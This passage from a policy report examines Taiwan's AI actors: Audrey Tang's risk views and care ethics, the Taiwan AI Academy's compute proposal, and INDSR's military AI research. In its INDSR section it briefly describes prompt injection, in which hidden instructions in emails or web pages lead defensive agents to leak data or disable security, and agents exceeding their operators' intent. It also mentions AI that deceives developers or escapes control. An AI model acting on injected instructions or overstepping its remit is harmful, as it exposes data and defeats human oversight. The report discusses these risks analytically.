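Tang has signed at least two public statements on AI, both in 2023. The first was the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May, which Tang signed as digital minister. The one-sentence statement calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but does not call for a moratorium.

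The second dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Tang says they and people from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wrote a declaration opposing a world in which people could use only a few companies' closed models. Tang was concerned about the concentration of power. But releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is irreversible too, because nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded. Tang mentions this permanence only as an advantage, because it lets a community keep an open model forever.

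In January 2026 Tang told Shapira that they still stood by the extinction statement. They had signed it partly to tell the world how little anyone knew about the shape of AI risks, and said that "mitigating" starts with "measuring". In an undated remark, Tang rated AI, pandemics and nuclear proliferation as similar risks, with climate change above them all. Yet a month after the debate, Tang (2026), in *Democratization*, said that in Taiwan "we do not talk about future extinction risk" but about the fraud people face now. That is surprising from someone who signed the statement, and it was not quite true of the government, which listed loss of human control as a risk that July.

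Tang's emphasis has changed more than their position. Then as now, they mainly wanted safety work to catch up. As minister in September 2023, they were already calling for an "AI race to safety", according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Minister Audrey Tang Attends Global Emerging Technology Summit* (2023). In a conversation with the technology critic Tristan Harris, published by the ministry, Tang described guardrails under which governments would identify developers who stayed out of that race and could quickly impose sanctions on them.

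Tang will not say how likely an AI catastrophe is. They told Shapira that their probability was "Not a Number", a programmer's term for a calculation with no valid result. They would not even agree that it was above 1%, though they put the chance of a nuclear war halving the world's population by 2100 at roughly 50%. Tang defines risk as capability divided by visibility, and says visibility into today's models is close to zero. If capability grows while visibility shrinks towards zero, this formula gives a risk that rises without limit, which is a reason for alarm even if nobody can estimate the probability.

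### The Oxford project on care

Tang works with Caroline Green, a social care researcher, at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Their project, Civic AI, draws on the political theorist Joan Tronto's ethics of care. In Accelerating AI Ethics' *6-Pack of Care* (2025), Tang compares AI to a gardener and people to plants, because AI acts thousands of times faster than people. Rules written by plants would mean little to a gardener, but a good gardener works at the speed of the garden. Tang also uses a Mandarin pun in which changing one character in "artificial intelligence" turns "human-made" into "humane", as an interviewer explained on SayIt (2026).

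The "6-Pack" is a set of six principles, which Tang turned into tests in the March 2026 speech:

| Principle | What to ask about an AI system |
|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Whose needs have institutions missed? |
| Responsibility | Who is accountable, and what happens when they fail? |
| Competence | Can people check the process, and does it fail on a small scale? |
| Responsiveness | Can those it harms contest the result and force a repair? |
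| Solidarity | Does it use open standards, and can people leave? |
| Symbiosis | Can it hand over its work or shut down? |

Tang says a system that fails any of these is not ready to serve a democratic community. *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care*, from the Institute for Ethics in AI, presents the principles as a complement to technical AI safety work, which it calls indispensable.

Green's example comes from social care in Britain. Over about two years, people who receive care, carers, care companies, policymakers and technology firms worked out what responsible use of AI in care would mean. The technology firms then wrote a pledge, and those that sign must set up ways to show they keep it. This covers the first two principles well. But a pledge alone would not let a care-home resident force a company to repair a harmful system, which is Tang's fourth test. Green also says the group did most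 of this work without AI, so the example shows the value of consulting people more than that of Civic AI.

### Reverse alignment

Alignment usually means making AI fit human values. "Reverse alignment" means changing institutions so that societies can use AI safely and share its benefits. According to RadicalxChange's *On Reverse Alignment*, Weyl proposed the idea, and 27 experts set it out, along with 12 "grand challenges", in a 2026 paper for the magazine *Noema*. Weyl argues that companies are investing in AI on the scale of the railways, while societies spend almost nothing on adapting to it.

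Tang wants people to be able to question, change, repair and leave the AI systems that affect them. Tang says they had come to believe by age 25 that no software is perfect, and that what matters is whether the people who inherit it can fix it. In the August talk they proposed a public record for each AI system showing which version is running, who authorised it, whom it affects and where to appeal. Tang complains that a company can currently make a model worse overnight without changing its version number.

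A procurement rule from Tang's time at the ministry shows how people could leave a system. The ministry could not hire the same supplier for two adjacent layers of a system. The two suppliers had to connect their work through open protocols and keep records of what passed between them, since each would want to blame the other if something broke. The ministry could then find and replace the faulty layer. Tang would apply the rule to AI by separating the model from the software that directs it. Anthropic makes both Claude and Claude Code, so a customer may be unable to tell which one failed or to replace only that part.

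Institutions change slowly, while AI changes monthly. Tang's best-known success, the 2015 consultation on Uber, found common ground in three weeks, but Tang says turning this into law and official practice took three years. Tang proposes writing rules about rights and procedures instead of particular capabilities, since a pedestrian's right of way does not go out of date when cars get faster. This would help rules last longer, but lawmakers would still have to pass them in time.

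### Objections

General models may outcompete narrow ones. Thompson told Tang that working on small models was like fixing bicycles for a road full of Lamborghinis. Tang replied that the big companies would need the mechanics, because a company with a half-trained model it could not trust would pause and look for people who knew how to inspect that design. Google's small Gemma models share an architecture with its large Gemini models, so Tang expects techniques developed on one to work on the other. Tang agreed with Thompson that this depends on the small-model researchers keeping up and on the company choosing to ask them. Tang's example of a company doing so came from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario.

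Tang acknowledges that commercial pressure works against their plan. They say that laboratories compete on public leaderboards, so a model that is better for human relationships but scores lower may never be released. Tang proposes regulation that makes switching easy. They cite a Utah law, due to apply from July 2026, that requires a social network to keep forwarding a user's new likes and followers after the user moves to a rival. Similar rules for AI would help a good narrow model win dissatisfied customers, but would not make it as capable as a general one.

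Many narrow AI systems may also be unsafe together, even if each is safe alone. Tang takes this risk seriously, and has cited a Google DeepMind paper arguing that very capable AI could emerge from many interacting agents. The Oxford project aims to develop tools that promote cooperation and discourage collusion, but this goal does not specify a method. In *Democratization*, Tang argues that no ministry could monitor millions of agents and that civil society groups should audit them. However, a group that audits a clinic's assistant may never see the insurer's agent it negotiates with, and Tang has no test for how the two behave together.

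No community in Taiwan can inspect foreign AI laboratories, but Tang has a partial answer for models that reach the country. Taiwan could measure the harm a foreign model does and keep it out of schools and workplaces until the harm stops. Communities can also retrain open models. The developers of Snowdon, a British model, started with Qwen and retrained it on principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Tang says that speakers of Tibetan could adapt Snowdon to their own language with relatively little computing power. Tang also has some access to the laboratories, and reports working closely with parts of Google and having given a talk at DeepMind.

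None of this covers a model that a company is still training or uses only internally. Tang wants developers to test for biological and cyber dangers before release, but nobody in Taiwan can make an American company do so. In 2025 Green asked whether the world needed more governance to prevent extremely powerful systems. Tang mentioned that nuclear powers had broadly agreed to keep AI out of launch decisions, but conceded that this was "not very comprehensive". Tang then discussed what researchers and civil society could do.

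Tang expects small disasters to come first and teach people how to prevent large ones, as SARS prepared Taiwan for COVID-19. Shapira objected, asking what would happen if an AI improved itself beyond recognition within a week. Tang accepted that this was plausible and said the outcome would depend on whether people directed the system towards defence or attack. Tang said they did not know which it would be. If an AI did improve that quickly, there would be no small disaster to learn from, and the checks would have to be in place already.

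## What do the Taiwan AI Academy and the defence think tank INDSR argue for?

The AIA wants Taiwan to train many more people to use, build and oversee AI. Since August 2026 it has also wanted the state to own large data centres and develop AI models for chosen industries. Researchers at INDSR want the armed forces to use AI in planning, command and cyber defence, with clear operating rules and people in charge of sensitive systems. The AIA's influence comes from the managers and officials who have taken its courses. INDSR depends on the defence ministry for its money and its board, and there is no public evidence that the ministry has adopted its advice on AI.

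### A school that began in factories

The Taiwan AI Academy (AIA) grew out of a project with manufacturers. In March 2017, a team led by James C. Liao, H. T. Kung and Sheng-Wei Chen began using AI to solve production problems, and it helped more than ten companies, according to AIA's *Vision & Mission*. Liao was president of Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, Chen was a researcher there, and Kung was a professor at Harvard. The team found many problems that AI could help with, but few people who understood both AI and a field such as chemical engineering. Tsai and Chen write in *From Talent to Sovereignty* that after six months the team concluded that training working engineers would be faster than waiting for universities to produce specialists.

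The academy opened in January 2018 with 210 students on a technical course and 320 on a course for managers. Formosa Plastics, Chi Mei, Inventec, Elan Microelectronics and MediaTek gave NT$30 million each, the Taipei Times reported. Sheng-Wei Chen, the first chief executive, has died. Kung has been president from the start, and Ming-Shun (Richie) Tsai is provost.

Ling-Jyh Chen, AIA's chief executive since January 2025, held posts in the NSTC's policy advisory office from March 2023 to December 2024, according to Chen's CV at Academia Sinica. For the last seven months of that period, Chen was also AIA's chief strategy officer. The NSTC published its draft of the AI Basic Act during those seven months. The CV does not mention any work on the draft, but the overlapping jobs show how close AIA is to the council that now leads on the Act.

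### Influence through training

By July 2026 AIA counted 13,140 alumni from more than 2,300 companies and other organisations, and 732 senior civil servants, all at grade 12 or above, who had taken part in its programmes. It says it has supported 31 ministries and agencies in work related to the AI Basic Act.

These are AIA's own figures, and they measure attendance. Tsai and Chen do not say what the 31 bodies received or whether any of them changed a rule as a result. The timing still favours the academy, because ministries face the January 2028 deadline and many of their officials have never had to judge the risks of an AI system. AIA offers to turn the Act's principles into training for boards and managers, guidance on responsible use, and practical cases. Tsai and Chen call this "governance translation" and say AIA is "not a regulator and should not become one".

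MODA recommends AIA's materials on responsible AI use in its guidelines for the AI industry, and two of AIA's certificates are on the government's list of AI qualifications for civil servants. A course AIA developed with the government's Civil Service Development Institute has reached more than 86,000 learners.

AIA worked with Meta, which MODA had fined in 2025, to produce the materials that MODA recommends. More than 3,000 citizens, experts, students and teachers also gave input, so Meta was far from the only influence. But a platform has more to gain from lessons on how users should behave than from lessons on what platforms owe their users, and AIA does not say how it handles this conflict of interest.

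### The August 2026 infrastructure proposal

AIA moved beyond education on 18 August 2026 by publishing its National AI Infrastructure proposal at a conference attended by Taiwan's vice-president, Hsiao Bi-khim. Tsai and Chen say that 20 people from universities, research institutes, technology companies, policy organisations, government and international institutions signed the proposal, but do not name them. They also say that its targets are recommendations, not government commitments.

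The proposal starts from the fact that Taiwan builds AI hardware but depends on other countries' models. Companies can adapt an open-weight model, which anyone can download, but Tsai and Chen doubt that adaptation alone gives Taiwan lasting control. AIA therefore recommends three things:

- **Models for chosen fields.** Taiwan would develop models in areas where it already has deep industrial or scientific knowledge. One possible size is about 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Developers would start from scratch where they had enough data, and otherwise continue training an open-weight model.
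- **State-owned computing.** Taiwan's facilities now draw tens of megawatts. They would grow to several hundred megawatts in the near term and to gigawatt scale by 2030. Private companies could help to build and run them.
- **Foreign partnerships.** Taiwan would offer industrial knowledge, training and computing, and would seek AI talent, shared data, joint cyber defence and space in data centres abroad.

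Tang also prefers models built for a purpose, though Tang emphasises small ones that a community can run itself.

The models cannot justify the data centres by themselves, as a rough calculation shows. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. For 100 billion parameters and a generous 15 trillion tokens, that makes:

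6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

Thirty megawatts can power about 20,000 Nvidia H100-class chips, a widely used type from 2022. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would finish training in about 13 days. A gigawatt of the same chips would finish in about nine hours. Experiments and failed runs could multiply the work several times, but Taiwan could still train such models on much less than a gigawatt.

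The case for a gigawatt therefore rests on the other uses AIA lists: AI agents that work for long periods, tests of cyber defences, government services and university research. Tsai and Chen do not estimate how much computing these would need.

They give no price either, but gigawatt-scale data centres elsewhere have cost several times the cabinet's four-year budget for its main AI programme. A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power all year would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours of electricity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Tsai and Chen concede that Taiwan is short of energy, computing power, data and people who have trained large models. Data centres abroad would ease the energy shortage, but Taiwan would then depend on the host country and on undersea cables, a problem for a plan meant to secure sovereignty. Tsai and Chen reply that sovereignty means keeping control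 of selected capabilities, and that partnerships can help with this.

Starting from open-weight models has a similar problem. Developers who chose a Chinese model such as Qwen would have to address the concerns behind the ban on Chinese AI in government agencies.

AIA worries most about dependence on foreign suppliers, though its courses also cover privacy, cybersecurity, accountability and human oversight. Tsai and Chen do not discuss AI that deceives its developers or escapes human control, although MODA's risk framework lists both dangers and the proposed data centres would run agents that work for long periods. They argue that organisations which build in governance early will move faster. That may be true of a bank adopting a chatbot, but it is less obviously true of a laboratory that finds a dangerous ability in its newest model and has to decide whether to stop.

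### Who pays for INDSR, and who runs it

INDSR is much closer to the state. Focus Taiwan reported in 2018 that its first head would be Feng Shih-kuan, who had just stepped down as defence minister. The defence ministry chooses all nine directors and three supervisors, and must approve the board's choice of chief executive. According to INDSR's 2024 accounts, NT$148.4 million (89%) of its NT$167.5 million income was a government operating subsidy. About NT$10 million more came from commissions and grants from the foreign ministry, the NSTC and the Mainland Affairs Council.

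INDSR's chairman is Huoh Shoou-yeh, a general who was chief of the general staff from 2007 to 2009. Shen Ming-shih is acting deputy chief executive for research. INDSR's English leadership page still lists Chen Ming-chi as chief executive, but the 2024 accounts describe Chen as the former chief executive. Neither source names a successor.

INDSR had 84 staff at the end of 2024, in four research divisions and the administration. Most of its technical work on AI comes from the Division of Cyber Security and Decision-Making Simulation, which runs a "War Room" for computer wargames. In 2024 the War Room simulated Chinese bombers attacking an American destroyer, and finished a project for the NSTC on using AI and simulation to find the best option in a given situation. INDSR's 2024 special issue on military simulation describes two other experiments. One combined wargame software with reinforcement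 learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to compare ways of stopping drones. The other tried out Anthropic's Claude 3.5 for the armed forces' computer wargames.

A 2025 INDSR study set out how a language model could assist wargamers without an internet connection:

1. The user moves a ready-trained model from the developer's cloud to a local computer.
2. Software cuts specialist documents into short passages and turns each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together.
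3. When the user asks a question, the software finds the closest passages and gives them to the model along with the question.

The model can then use military knowledge that wasn't in its training data, without retraining. An offline system also keeps sensitive questions off a foreign company's servers. But the model can still misread a passage, or answer confidently when the documents are wrong.

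Several researchers write about AI in INDSR's fortnightly bulletin:

| Researcher | Last confirmed post | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Hsieh Pei-shiue | Associate research fellow (2024); cyber security and simulation division (June 2026) | AI law, American military AI, wargames |
| Wu Tsung-han | Assistant research fellow (2024); defence strategy and resources division (June 2026) | AI in cyberattacks and disinformation |
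| Chen Ying-hsuan | Division of Chinese politics, military and warfighting concepts (January 2026) | Chinese military propaganda |
| Huang Cheng-hsun | Research assistant (2024) | AI with both civilian and military uses, AI agents in an American operation |

Other contributors include Tang Ming-hua on drone swarms and Lin Chau-luen on AI in command and control, both in INDSR's November 2025 issue.

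### Faster planning and the question of targets

Hsieh's *美軍 GenAI.mil 平台部署* (January 2026) examines the American armed forces' use of GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that gives about three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial language models. Hsieh argues that such models could transform wargames. Staff officers now spend weeks preparing a game and hundreds of hours combining data from incompatible systems. A language model could cut planning from days or weeks to hours or even minutes, and let officers compare many more options.

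Hsieh gives little evidence for this. The only measured gain in the article is a 30 to 50% saving in time spent on routine tasks such as reports and purchase requests. An officer can check a purchase request against the rules, but may not learn that a quickly written war plan was bad until the fighting starts.

In the article, Hsieh also expects armies to compress large models into smaller ones that run on vehicles and drones, because jamming could cut soldiers off from the cloud on the battlefield. A drone could then take a vague order such as "search the village ahead", plan its own route and identify targets. Hsieh does not say who would approve a strike or what should happen if the drone mistakes a civilian for a soldier.

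Hsieh considers operating rules urgent. American units received orders to use AI before they received instructions on how to use it, so soldiers might give a model information above its security clearance or install unchecked code. Allies also need common data standards so that their systems can work together. These rules would not settle when a machine may use force.

### Where people should keep control

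INDSR's researchers are clearer about human control outside the battlefield. Hsieh argues in *創新優先或安全治理？* (June 2026) that an AI agent should have only the access it needs. If it attempts something risky, such as making a very large payment or opening secret medical records, the system should stop and wait for a manager's approval.

Hsieh is more relaxed about developers, welcoming the worldwide move away from strict AI laws and judging regulation by its flexibility and support for business. Hsieh suggests that the AI Basic Act's exemption for research could persuade foreign companies to train models in Taiwan and adapt them later for stricter markets. In the same article, Hsieh warns that Anthropic's Mythos model can find and exploit software flaws by itself, and says that governments must balance innovation against "digital arms control". Hsieh does not address the conflict between this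 warning and the exemption. The exemption covers training, and a model can gain such abilities at that stage, before anyone puts it to use.

Wu's article in the same issue, *英國示警 AI 加劇混合威脅風險*, discusses a speech by the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Wu argues that AI helps attackers find weaknesses, write malicious code and move through a network so quickly that defenders will need AI agents too. But an attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, and the agent may then leak data or disable a security measure. An agent can also go further than its operator intended, and the effects can spread before anyone notices.

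Wu therefore wants defensive agents that people can control, audit and reverse, and wants people to keep the final say over sensitive systems. This is hard to combine with defence at machine speed, because an agent that waits for approval loses the speed that makes it useful. Wu's partial answer is to have agents carry out steps that people have authorised in advance. That works for isolating an infected computer, which staff can reconnect later. But authorising an agent in advance to cut power to a hospital or strike back at another country's network would amount to giving up control.

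### China's military AI and its propaganda

INDSR's *2025 中共政軍發展評估報告* (2025), its yearly report on the Chinese Communist Party and army, describes Chinese AI for wargames, image analysis, robot dogs and autonomous weapons. It says the army and China Mobile have developed a military 5G network that could link more than 10,000 robots. The army has also built a chatbot, ChatBIT, on Meta's open Llama model, and has begun using DeepSeek to help manage its hospitals. Part of this comes from press reports, and the use of AI in hospitals is little evidence of how well it would work in an invasion.

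In *近期解放軍對台軍事宣傳的趨勢* (January 2026), a study of propaganda, Chen counted 18 public posts by the media centre of China's Eastern Theatre Command during three days of exercises around Taiwan in December 2025. The centre used AI to make dramatic images and effects, borrowed Taiwanese internet slang and added English for foreign viewers. Chen argues that the constant repetition is meant to make people in Taiwan feel that war is coming and resistance is useless.

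The count of what the centre published doesn't show whether anyone in Taiwan changed their mind. INDSR commissions regular opinion polls on defence and could use them to test this, but Chen's article cites none. Wu adds that AI-made disinformation is often meant to spread doubt and anger rather than to convince people of a particular story, so a poll that measured only belief in a false claim would miss some of the damage.

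### What the defence ministry is doing

The researchers' articles are not ministry policy. The ministry listed a new AI office under its headquarters on 1 October 2025. Lieutenant General Huang Wen-chi, the ministry's director of strategic planning, told legislators the office worked mainly on detecting objects in images and video and protecting computers from hackers. Any use in combat would depend on how the technology developed, the Taipei Times reported. The minister, Wellington Koo, said the office was still in a trial phase with no timetable for expansion, according to t.media.

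In its *Key Points of National Defense Policy* (2025), Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense promises an AI-assisted battlefield management platform to help commanders decide and engage faster. It also says that unmanned systems and AI-assisted decisions will help technology replace manpower. The ministry's Defense Innovation Office, launched in 2024 to find useful civilian technology, planned a series of small purchases for 2026, the Taipei Times reported in October 2025. Because MODA's risk framework excludes defence systems, the defence ministry will largely set its own limits on these technologies.

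Hsu, an officer in the military's Information, Communications and Electronic Force Command, not INDSR, has published a longer list of dangers than Hsieh or Wu. In *The Military Use of AI*, a paper for the British think tank RUSI, Hsu warns of unpredictable systems, unclear responsibility, greater use of force and soldiers who lose their traditional skills. Hsu still thinks AI could help offset China's advantage in numbers.

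INDSR and the ministry agree on much, including the need for faster command and more drones. But the ministry published its plans and opened its AI office before Hsieh, Wu and Chen wrote the articles described here, so those articles cannot have prompted either step. INDSR's accounts list a commissioned 2024 study predicting that AI would automate both cyberattack and defence, but do not record how it was used.

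INDSR may have more influence in private. Eight generals and 33 other officers spent time there in 2024, and its researchers held 56 seminars and other sessions with them. In December 2025 it published a special issue on the military in 2035, which included a strategy by 紀東昀 for the armed forces' use of AI. INDSR restricted access to the issue, so the public cannot compare its advice with what the ministry does next.
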